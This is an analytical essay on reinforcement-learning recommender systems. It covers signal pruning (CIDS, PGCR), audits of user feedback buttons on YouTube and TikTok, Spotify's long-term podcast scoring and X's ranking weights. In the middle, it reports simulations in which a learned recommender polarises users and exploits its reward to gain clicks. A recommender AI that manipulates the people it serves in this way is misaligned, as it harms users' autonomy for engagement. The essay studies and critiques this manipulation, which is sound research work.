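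A system can try to learn which features to keep instead of being given a list. *On Causally Disentangled State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2024) proposes a method called CIDS, short for causal-indispensable state representations. It keeps the parts of the state that recommendations directly change, such as browsing history, and anything that influences those parts, as age might. It drops the rest.

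Wang and colleagues first train an ordinary policy with DDPG, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and record sessions from its best version. Next, they use the recordings to learn which parts of the state are linked to recommendations and which are linked to each other. Finally, they train a new policy using only the parts of the state they have kept.

In the second phase, the method looks for the parts of the state that recommendations change by maximising

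$$I(D_{t+1};\, a_t \mid D_t) - \lambda_1 \lVert M \rVert_1$$

D_t is the parts of the state that recommendations are currently estimated to change, and a_t is the recommendation. The first term, conditional mutual information, measures how much knowing the recommendation reduces uncertainty about the next values of those parts, given their current values. M is a row of zeros and ones that marks the links from recommendations to the state. The last term adds a penalty of λ₁ for each link, so a larger λ₁ leads to a smaller state.

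CIDS searches for influences such as age by looking for relationships that appear only in a subset of the data. Suppose older users finish gardening clips and younger users finish gaming clips. Age and the recommended topic may be unrelated across all sessions, but they become related among sessions in which the user finished the clip. CIDS takes this kind of pattern as a sign that age influences the history. This inference assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both sides of a link, which is a demanding assumption because the app can't measure factors such as boredom.

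CIDS does not use reward to decide what to keep, so it can make two kinds of mistake by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues. It would keep a record of regret that changes after each recommendation, even if regret never affected watch time or whether users returned. It could also drop something that affected only the reward and no part of the state that recommendations change, although the best clip might depend on it.

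The evidence comes from standard datasets and from VirtualTaobao, a simulator built on data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. On MovieLens-100k, adding CIDS to DDPG raised recall, the share of relevant items that the system finds, from 0.461 to 0.723. On the larger MovieLens-1M, recall barely changed, from 0.7440 to 0.7442, though precision rose from 0.431 to 0.452.

The paper also reports gains on two book datasets, but its figures for plain DDPG there look unreliable. The Douban-Book row is identical to the MovieLens-100k row, including the margins of error. On BookCrossing, recall and accuracy are exactly a tenth of the MovieLens-1M figures, with the same margins of error. The comparisons with plain DDPG on these two datasets are weak evidence until someone repeats them.

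Testing different values of λ₁ in the simulator is more informative. With no penalty on links, the click rate after 100,000 training steps was 53.6%. It rose to 68.0% at a λ₁ of 0.0001 and to 77.9% at 0.0005, then fell to 51.5% at 0.0009. Results at the extreme settings had standard deviations of 17 to 19 points between runs, but the pattern fits the theory that surplus signals make learning harder and heavy pruning removes signals the policy needs.

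### PGCR: keeping what changes the reward

The same researchers later added reward to the selection. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2025) describes PGCR, a method for recommenders that learn from a fixed log instead of live experiments. PGCR looks for changes to the state that don't affect the reward, then trains an encoder to ignore them.

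A previously trained expert policy first recommends an item in some state, and the system records the reward. A second policy, the *causal agent*, then takes a different action, which leads to a modified state. The expert repeats its original recommendation there, and the system records the new reward. The causal agent's own reward is

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\, W_1(P', P)\big)$$

where P and P′ are the distributions of the expert's reward in the original and modified states. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. If the distributions are identical the agent earns 1, and it earns less as they move apart. It therefore learns to produce states that differ from the original in ways that don't affect the reward.

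In the second stage, an encoder φ turns each original state s and its modified version s′ into two short lists of numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists, ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖². The recommendation policy then learns from the encoder's output.

PGCR's weakness is that it compares only the current session's reward. Suppose two users are identical except that one reported regret, and both watch A for 10 minutes in the current session. W₁ is zero, so PGCR treats the report as irrelevant and the encoder learns to ignore it. A recommender whose objective counts both sessions would then earn 18 minutes instead of 19.

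Wang and colleagues prove that a policy can rely on the encoded state without losing reward. Their proof assumes that the encoded state captures everything relevant to the immediate reward and the next encoded state, much like the two conditions in the SlateQ paper, but the training procedure tests modified states only against the immediate reward.

The encoder could also bring the squared distance to zero by giving every state the same numbers, which would discard everything about the user. As published, the algorithm trains the encoder on this distance alone and includes nothing to prevent this collapse.

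Wang and colleagues tested PGCR with three reinforcement learning algorithms on four datasets they converted into simulated environments: MovieLens-1M, Coat, KuaiRec and KuaiRand. Average total reward rose in all twelve combinations of algorithm and dataset. With DDPG on KuaiRec, a video recommendation dataset, it rose from 9.2 to 14.2, with wide spreads of 4.1 and 4.9. The ranges implied by the spreads overlap in every combination, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

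A control experiment raises the possibility that some of PGCR's gain has nothing to do with choosing the right signals. Wang and colleagues replaced the causal agent's modified states with randomly sampled ones, and total reward fell in all twelve combinations, which they take as evidence that the causal agent matters. Yet the random version still had a higher average than the plain algorithm every time, such as 10.4 against 9.2 with DDPG on KuaiRec. Training an encoder to match randomly paired states should destroy information about users. Either the encoder kept much of that information, or these simulated environments reward a policy for something other than using it.

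### What real training adds

The exact criteria describe what an optimal policy could ignore. A trained network may keep using a signal that doesn't help it earn reward, because the reward usually doesn't penalise using one. If two clips would earn the same reward, a policy can choose between them by the time of day, the user's phone model or an old survey answer without losing reward. The network may also have learned a coincidence in its training data. So if an auditor changes a signal and the recommendation changes, she has shown that the policy responds to the signal, but not that the signal helps it earn reward.

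Networks can also fail to use signals that would help. Suppose regretful users return with a probability of 0.79 after A. B then yields slightly more time from them than A (18 minutes against 17.9), and using the survey answers adds an average of 3 seconds per user. Because returning is partly random, the app would have to observe about 6,600 regretful users after A before the gap exceeded twice its standard error. If only one user in a hundred answers the survey, observing that many would take about 1.3 million users.

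An average loss of 3 seconds per user can hide a large effect on a few people. If using a signal would add 10 minutes of watch time for one user in a thousand, it would raise the average by only 0.6 seconds. Training may well produce a policy that ignores that signal, and engineers who look only at average watch time would have little reason to notice.

More data doesn't help if it never includes the relevant choice. If an app has always played A, its logs don't show what regretful users do after B. No method can learn from those logs alone that these users would all come back after B, so their survey answers may look useless even with a long horizon.

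In a simulation, Ie and colleagues compared SlateQ with a version of Q-learning that treats each possible set of three items as a separate action. In theory, that version finds the best policy if it explores enough. In practice, it had 1,140 sets to learn about and earned an average reward of 164.2 per session, against 170.7 for SlateQ and 160.6 for random recommendations. A large set of signals creates the same difficulty as a large set of actions.

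Learned states are also difficult to inspect. Hallak and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic features lose the meaning that hand-built ones have, which makes the results hard to analyse. A learned state is a list of unlabelled numbers, and an auditor can't tell by reading it whether information about regret is spread across many of them or missing altogether.

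## What discarded signals mean for users

People also send a recommender signals on purpose when they press "not interested", dislike a video or delete it from their watch history to see less of something. Researchers outside a platform can test whether such a signal changes the recommendations, but if it doesn't, they can't tell where in the pipeline it was lost.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

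*Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, was probably the largest experimental audit of YouTube by independent researchers at the time. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the volunteers were randomly assigned to six groups. For four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". For a control group, it sent nothing, and the sixth group never saw the button.

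Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos, about five each. Mozilla paired every rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of the 163 million pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated similarity for the rest.

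Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" worked best, preventing 43% of bad recommendations relative to the control group, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of the control group's recommendations were bad. If the same reductions applied to everything YouTube recommended, 1,000 recommendations would include 23 bad ones with no feedback, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel". This conversion is rough because Mozilla calculated the reductions only from pairs that people had judged.

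YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work.

YouTube's point about topics is fair, since someone who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news of the war. Mozilla concedes that a single press needn't suppress a whole topic. But YouTube's reply doesn't cover the "don't recommend channel" button. In the control group, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. With the button, the figure was 0.1%, but it should have been zero. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, which YouTube could reasonably treat as a change of mind, but Mozilla doubts that this accounts for every case.

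### Scripted accounts on YouTube and TikTok

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from August 2022. The study used 140 sock-puppet accounts, each operated by a script. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right), then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic, using the same method each time. "Not interested" reduced the topic's share of the homepage by an average of 88%.

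The samples were small. For antitheism, five accounts recorded ten recommendations each, so the drop from 42% to 2% was a drop from 21 videos to 1. The drop was probably real, because the accounts that did nothing at this stage saw somewhat more of their topic.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube. The table sets the survey beside both experiments.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's homepage share (Liu and colleagues) | Effectiveness according to people who had used it, out of 5 | Adults who knew of it |
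|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on the video disliked | 2.52 | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 | 56% |

Users' ratings match Mozilla's ranking better than they match the ranking from the scripted accounts. This is probably because the scripts repeatedly pressed "not interested" on a single topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected a handful of videos over several months and otherwise watched what they liked, perhaps including videos similar to those they had rejected. The button seems to work when someone uses it persistently and does nothing to contradict it, but most people don't use YouTube that way.

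Both studies found weaker effects in the sidebar beside a playing video than on the homepage, and no button had a significant effect in the sidebar for the scripted accounts. Mozilla suggests that YouTube gives feedback less weight when it has data on what someone is watching. Another possibility, which would produce the same recommendations, is that the models that fill the sidebar never receive the button press.

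Most people never send these signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on information from the platforms, reports that on most platforms at most a few percent of users touch the ranking controls. Design is part of the reason. Mozilla's volunteers sent 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos when they had the extra button and 37 when they didn't. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people added too much noise, but it became significant (50 against 23) when Mozilla excluded everyone with more than 50 submissions. As with the survey that only one user in a hundred answers, a policy may learn little from such rare signals even when the state includes them.

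In the newest test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained TikTok accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account by resending its viewing history to TikTok's servers under new names, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on.

In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in the feed of an account with no history, even though those accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the press had to outweigh the watch time. In the main experiment, pressing "not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of 15 runs, and the two were about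 equally effective in the others.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse if such an account received significantly more of the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped, relapses occurred in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Relapses were less common after "not interested".

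None of these experiments shows how a reinforcement learning policy treats a button press, because a supervised ranker could have produced every result above. Google has documented reinforcement learning in parts of YouTube, but neither Mozilla nor Liu and colleagues could know which models produced the recommendations they recorded. TikTok has described its feed only in broad terms and isn't known to use reinforcement learning.

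### What people do and what they say they want

The app records the same watch time whether a user returns to betting videos because she has changed her mind or because she is giving in to a habit she wants to break.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences. Her impulsive preferences can keep her watching whether or not she thinks it worthwhile. When nothing pulls her in, she decides whether to continue based on her reflective preferences. These also determine whether she uses the platform at all, given how her sessions tend to go. The platform in the model aims to maximise her reflective utility, but it observes only her engagement.

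A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first clip of a session is worth 5 points to the user on reflection, and every further clip subtracts 1 point for lost time. After each clip, she gets drawn into another with probability p. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) extra clips and a session is worth 5 − p/(1 − p) points.

When p is 0.5, she watches two clips on average and gains 4 points. If the app finds more compelling clips and p rises to 0.8, she watches five and gains only 1 point. Once p passes 5/6, sessions leave her worse off and she deletes the app. Judged by her watch time, the app would have seemed to improve steadily until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this pattern in their fuller model.

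Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the app had found more clips that she valued on reflection, she would have watched for longer too. Watch time alone can't separate the two cases, so a benevolent platform would need another signal, such as the reports of regret in the earlier example.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they showed 806 users tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for them and tweets from a purely chronological feed, and asked for their opinions of both. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall,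 but not its political ones.

The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers, the risk YouTube gave as its reason for not filtering topics. Twitter's ranker was trained with supervised learning, so a ranker can fail to reflect what users would endorse even without reinforcement learning.

### How a policy could gain by changing people

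A long horizon adds a different problem, because a policy that counts later rewards may collect more reward by changing what users want than by learning what they already want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this *user tampering* in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

One example involves two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a news app. The app has shown both the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The app assigns them the same state, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

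To represent the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a causal influence diagram with an extra variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that the state doesn't record. The user's next state depends on the current state, the recommendation and θ. The reward comes from comparing successive states, for example by checking whether the number of clicks has gone up. One more arrow runs from the recommendation to the later value of θ, because what people read can change what they care about. These arrows create the path

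$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

This is the route in Everitt and colleagues' example, where posts change a user's opinions and her opinions change what she clicks. If some change in opinion would raise later reward, then in the theory's terms the policy has an instrumental goal to cause that change.

The path makes tampering possible, but training may not produce it, so Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish learnable tampering from exploited tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the policy has such a goal. A policy *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change opinions.

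A simulation tested for exploitation. In it, an app recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last article counts almost as much as the first. Each simulated user has a fixed probability of clicking on each source. In the order left-wing, centrist and right-wing, these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the "strong left" user and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the "centrist". The other users are a moderate left-winger and two right-wingers who mirror the left-wing users.

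In the simulation, users' preferences change only when they receive articles from the opposing side. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing articles have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing articles. Centrists' preferences don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from one side would be unrealistic.

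Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks, but adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article. This raises the total expected clicks if at least eight more articles follow, but never does so when the horizon is one article.

Repeating the tactic produces many more clicks. Showing the user 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones would produce about 18, because after the first seven she would click on three in four left-wing articles.

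Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a policy with basic Q-learning, without a neural network, because this method provably converges to the best policy. The policy learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks indicated what kind of user was reading. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user articles he already liked.

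The pattern held over 10,000 test sessions per user, and the policy also polarised users whose opinions were not represented in training. It showed right-wing articles to users it had already identified as left-wing, which is good evidence of exploitation because doing so would not serve a policy optimised only for immediate clicks.

Another of their conclusions, that a recommender could do about as well without tampering, is weaker. They infer it from a simple alternative that recommends ten articles at random and then sticks to whichever source has done best. This alternative earned rewards similar to the policy's. But ten random articles include three or four from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1, those would raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to roughly 0.55. Some of the alternative's reward therefore came from accidentally polarising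 users.

### The objection that polarisation was built in

The simulated users became polarised because their designers wrote a rule that polarised them. The results do not show that real people would respond the same way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that they simplified a real effect and wanted to know whether an algorithm would use such an effect if it existed. As evidence for the effect, they cite Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), who paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the other political side. After a month, Republicans had become substantially more conservative, but the shift among Democrats was small and not statistically significant. At best, this supports a rule that applies mainly to Republicans. The study also measured attitudes over a month, whereas the simulation changes the odds of a click from one article to the next.

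The reply does succeed for the narrower claim. When there was a dependable way to make users easier to please, ordinary reinforcement learning found it without being told to look for it. The same could happen outside politics. An app might learn to show people a few frightening health videos because doing so makes them click on reassuring ones for weeks.

It is much less certain that training on a real platform would find such an opportunity. The simulated policy had three actions and five kinds of user, while a platform has millions of videos and has to detect small, delayed effects in noisy data. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that nobody had yet repeated their result with deep Q-learning, which is closer to what companies use. The training horizon also matters. OneRec's single-video objective doesn't reward changing a user's mind, but YouTube's REINFORCE model counted rewards over several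 hours, which is long enough for a change in the user's mood to increase the total.

### Preferences the user brought and preferences she acquired

Tampering is hard to detect afterwards, partly because the state in the simulation keeps only six totals: the number of articles shown from each source and the number of clicks on each. It doesn't record the order in which articles were shown and clicked.

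Two users might each have clicked on six of ten left-wing articles and one of eight right-wing articles. One saw the left-wing articles first, so her six clicks reflect opinions she already held. The other saw the right-wing articles first, so the app may have caused some of her interest in left-wing ones. Their states are identical, so the policy treats both as users who like left-wing articles, and showing them more appears to serve both well.

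Here the designers discarded a signal that would have helped. If the platform keeps the full log, an auditor can use the order of events to see that the second user's clicks came after a run of opposing articles. Even then, she couldn't be sure that the app had changed any one person, who might have become more interested in politics because of an election. To estimate the app's effect, she would need to know people's opinions before the first recommendation, or compare them with a group who received randomly chosen articles.

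Adding a survey of political opinions to the recommender's state wouldn't protect users if the reward stayed the same. In the simulation, it would let the policy skip the first phase and start polarising them sooner.

One proposal is to build a model of each user's original preferences and reward the policy for the clicks that this model predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. The policy then gets no reward for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a serious drawback in this, because people also change for reasons of their own. Someone who develops an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on her original preferences.

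### Penalising changes in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) try to allow some changes in users' preferences and prevent others. They reject the simpler solution of shortening the recommender's planning horizon, because a short-sighted recommender can still shift preferences in bad directions.

The method first uses past interactions to train a model that predicts how users will behave, and how their preferences will change, under a policy nobody has deployed yet. It then defines "safe" policies and a trust region around them, within which a recommender's influence counts as acceptable. In experiments, recommenders trained to stay inside the region still generated engagement and avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable.

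A simple objective in this spirit would be

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

where D is the predicted difference between users' preferences under the new policy and under a safe one, and λ is the price of each unit of difference. In the example with a factor of 1.1, opening with one right-wing article gains 0.86 clicks over the whole session and moves the strong left user's click probability by 0.04. The penalty has to exceed 21.5 clicks per unit before that stops being worthwhile.

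The result also depends heavily on the predictive model. Suppose engineers set λ at 25, but the model predicts a shift of 0.02 when the real one is 0.04. The penalty is then only half a click, and the recommender again scores higher by polarising the user. The model has to learn from the same behavioural records that fail to distinguish Alice from Bob. Those records also can't show the effect of a run of right-wing articles if no past recommender tried one.

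Somebody also has to decide which policies are safe. If the reference is a chronological feed, whatever that feed does to people counts as acceptable. Using the platform's current recommender as the reference preserves any distortion already there. Carroll and colleagues require designers to state this choice openly, so an auditor can at least examine it.

### A second module that discourages long sessions

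*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) addresses compulsive use instead of changed opinions. Its recommender has two modules. PutIn receives a reward of 1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it. PutOut receives 1 when she avoids content and −1 when she stays too long.

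Both modules are bandits, so the recommender isn't a reinforcement learning system in the sense that Afsar and colleagues use. The reinforcement learners in this experiment are the simulated users. Each combines a habit system, which repeats whatever has felt good, with a planning system, which looks ahead:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)$$

A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. She can pursue a healthy goal, wait or go on social media. A short visit has, for example, a 50% chance of becoming a long one, and long visits can have harmful after-effects. She resembles the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, except that the habit system replaces the impulsive preferences.

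Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users for whom the majority of content was addictive ended up behaving addictively. Adding PutOut reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform, which no company would accept. The version they recommend updates both modules after every interaction, whichever module made the recommendation. It substantially reduced addictive behaviour, and more users settled into moderate use. The results were similar when the recommender chose from 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

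The researchers acknowledge that their users are synthetic and simple, and that addictive behaviour persisted under difficult conditions. A more basic limitation is that PutOut treats staying too long as bad by definition. This is true in the simulation because the designers attached the harm to long sessions. A real platform would apply the same penalty to someone who scrolls for two hours and regrets it as to someone who spends two hours on a lecture course she is glad to have found.

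## What discarded signals mean for platforms and creators

Discarding signals can also hurt a platform. Spotify's podcast recommender used to pick the new show that a listener was most likely to try, without considering whether she would come back to it. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a method that values a first listen by how much she listens to the show over the next two months. Several parts of the app now use this method.

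### How Spotify values a first listen

For a show the listener has never played, the score is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = P(s,a) \times \big(1 + V(s,a)\big)$$

P is the probability that a listener in state s tries show a if the app recommends it. V, which Spotify calls stickiness, is the expected number of days she returns to the show in the following 60. The 1 counts the day of the first listen.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying show A and would return on 2 later days, and a 6% chance of trying show B and would return on 9. The old method picks A because she is more likely to try it. The new method scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, so it picks B.

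Spotify took P from the old recommender unchanged. To estimate V, it found people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days they returned. It then fitted a model to predict this count from a listener's tastes. Both parts are supervised predictions, and only the way Spotify combines them is reinforcement learning. Maystre and colleagues describe the method as a single step of policy improvement, which changes one recommendation at a time, assuming the rest of the app will carry on as before.

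A stricter formula would subtract the listening that would have happened without the recommendation. Spotify skips this step for new shows because people rarely find a particular new show on their own. Users in a control group, for whom the system chose shows but never displayed them, were about a tenth as likely to discover those shows.

Spotify first tested the method on a banner near the top of the home screen. For one week, users in 12 markets each received one recommendation from a short list of shows exclusive to Spotify. Maystre and colleagues randomly assigned them to the old policy, the new one or one of two simpler versions of the new one. For about 37% of users, all four policies would have picked the same show. Among the other 63%, fewer people tried the recommended show under the new policy than under the old one, but the new policy led to 81% more minutes with the show over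 60 days and 32% more days of listening.

The median number of minutes also rose by more than 80%, so a handful of enthusiasts can't explain the gain. But these figures count only the recommended show, and users may have listened less to other podcasts. A nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations measured podcast listening across the app, which was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. That is a better guide to how much listening Spotify had been losing with the old method, because it accounts for listening that the new recommendations displaced. The gain also took weeks to build up, so a short test would have understated it.

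### What Spotify gains by discarding signals

The new method still discards a lot of data. For each day, it records only whether the listener played the recommended show, and it ignores whether they found the show through search or the banner. Ignoring the source lets Spotify learn from discoveries anywhere in the app. The model's predictions closely matched the results of the banner test, which suggests that little was lost.

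The main benefit is that learning takes less data. Maystre and colleagues used the banner data to compare their method with a broader one that measures all podcast listening in the 60 days after a recommendation. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, the broader method couldn't distinguish the old policy from the new one. Its standard error was more than 350 times larger, and since the data required grow with the square of the error, it would need over 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise.

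That saving depends on the assumption that recommending a show affects only how much people listen to that show. If a poor recommendation annoys someone into closing the app, the broader method includes the loss, though noise obscures it, while Spotify's method leaves it out. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge such side effects but chose not to model them.

Pruning can also make a recommender faster to run. If Spotify applied the full method to shows people already follow, it would have to update each listener's history with each show and recalculate V almost in real time, which would require expensive infrastructure. For new shows, Spotify needs only two histories, "never played" and "just played for the first time". Maystre and colleagues don't report how much time this saves.

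It is less clear that pruning reduces the personal data a platform holds. The old method could learn from a record of whether people played what the banner showed them, while the new one needs 60 days of listening after each discovery. But by the time of the data comparison, Spotify no longer had the large set of past discoveries it had used to train the model, so the researchers had to use part of the test data instead.

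### How creators might respond

Counting days instead of minutes could matter a lot to podcasters. Over 60 days, someone who plays a five-minute news show every day can return on 59 days and listen for about 5 hours. A fan of a weekly two-hour show who plays each episode in one sitting returns on about 8 days and listens for 16 hours. If both shows are equally likely to attract a first listen, the formula strongly favours the daily one. A weekly podcaster who understood this could split each episode into several parts. New podcasts have a different problem. Nobody discovered them 60 days ago, so Spotify has to start from a general estimate.

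We don't know whether podcasters have reacted this way, and evidence about other creators is limited. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that YouTube's recommendations might push creators towards outrage and conspiracy theories, and say that journalists routinely face pressure to alter stories to suit the metrics. Their suggestion about YouTube is plausible, but they don't measure how a change in the recommender affected what creators made.

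### Replies, likes and the weights on X

Creators on X can look up some of the signals that count, because the company has published code and ranking weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed the ranking system that X made public in 2023. For each request, that system gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool. A neural network then predicts the probability of each reaction to each remaining post, and a weighted sum of these probabilities determines the order:

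$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k and w_k is its weight. A reply has a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. This is a supervised ranker, not a reinforcement learning policy, and X chooses the weights separately.

Adding up the predictions lets a high chance of one reaction make up for a low chance of another. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a retweet and a 40% chance of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.57. Another post has chances of 3%, 3% and 10%, and scores 0.405 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.485. The first post ranks higher although the second is more likely to get a reply. Li and Gao call this *engagement fungibility*.

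Li and Gao argue that it helps unreliable sources, whose posts draw relatively more quick reactions. They labelled posts about the 2024 US election by the reliability of the sites linked in them. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes for low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as thoughtful responses, which seems too generous because some replies are just short insults.

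To test the effect of the scoring rule, they simulated the spread of 5,000 posts. One alternative rule was a gate, which cuts a post's score when the weighted predictions for replies and quotes fall below a threshold:

$$S_{\text{gate}} = S \times \sigma\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{slow}} - \theta}{c}\right)$$

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how gradually the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the simulation, where a median post gets about 101 exposures, the gate lowered the average exposure of low-credibility posts by 37.8 relative to high-credibility ones.

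Changing the weights had much less effect than the gate. Weights that X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 and gave quotes the same weight. In the simulation, they changed the relative exposure of low-credibility posts by +0.8, with a standard error of 0.71, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one (correlation 0.995). Li and Gao also tried 2,083 combinations of weights. About three quarters of them helped low-credibility posts, and only 1% had even half the gate's effect.

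The study's title overstates its results. Low-credibility posts didn't receive more exposure overall. On X they averaged about a third of the impressions that high-credibility posts received, so the gate would widen that difference. The gate also doesn't detect false claims. Posts with fact-checking notes from X users relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would demote them slightly less.

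The simulation also uses a much smaller ranker than X's and keeps every post fixed, so it can't show what happened on X after August, when creators had less reason to write posts that provoke replies. A creator who had relied on such posts could lose a lot of exposure even if the change barely affected the average post.

### When the weights are a reward function

Part of this lesson applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy earns 13.5 for each reply, 1 for each retweet and 0.5 for each like. The expected total reward from showing post a in state s is

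$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where V(s′) is the reward still to come from the user's next state. If γ is 0, only the weighted sum remains. A policy that always chose the post with the highest expected reward would then make the same choice as X's formula, provided both used the same predictions, and likes could make up for missing replies in exactly the same way.

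With a longer horizon, the second term can change the order, as it did for clips A and B in the video app. Changing a weight would also change what the policy learns from then on. Li and Gao's finding that X's new weights hardly changed the ranking doesn't apply to such a system, because they kept the predictions fixed and estimated only the immediate effect.

The gate is harder to transfer to a reward function because it uses predictions about a post, while a reward function normally uses what one person did. If a like counted only when the same person also replied, most likes would add nothing to the reward. Designers could reward the predicted chance of a reply instead, but the policy might then learn to exploit errors in the prediction, as OneRec did when its reward was a predicted view.

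### Users who act together

Some groups of users deliberately engage with work they believe a platform suppresses, such as books by marginalised authors, to make its recommender account for what it has been missing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies these groups. Its model uses collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of others, and involves no reinforcement learning.

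The recommender in the model arranges ratings in a table of users and items, then keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose 100 mainstream readers each rate a popular book 1, 9 niche readers each rate a niche book 1, and every other rating is 0. Each pattern's strength, its singular value, is the square root of its number of readers, which is 10 for the popular book and 3 for the niche one. If the recommender discards anything weaker than 4, it loses the niche readers' tastes and offers them the popular book.

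Now suppose 20 mainstream readers also rate the niche book to help. If they rate it 0.5, the weaker pattern reaches only 3.6 and the recommender still discards it. At 0.8 it reaches 4.3, and the niche readers get their book. Above 1, the helpers would appear to prefer the niche book themselves and would start receiving it. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such an effective range exists when the two groups' tastes differ enough, and they give an algorithm for finding a suitable rating.

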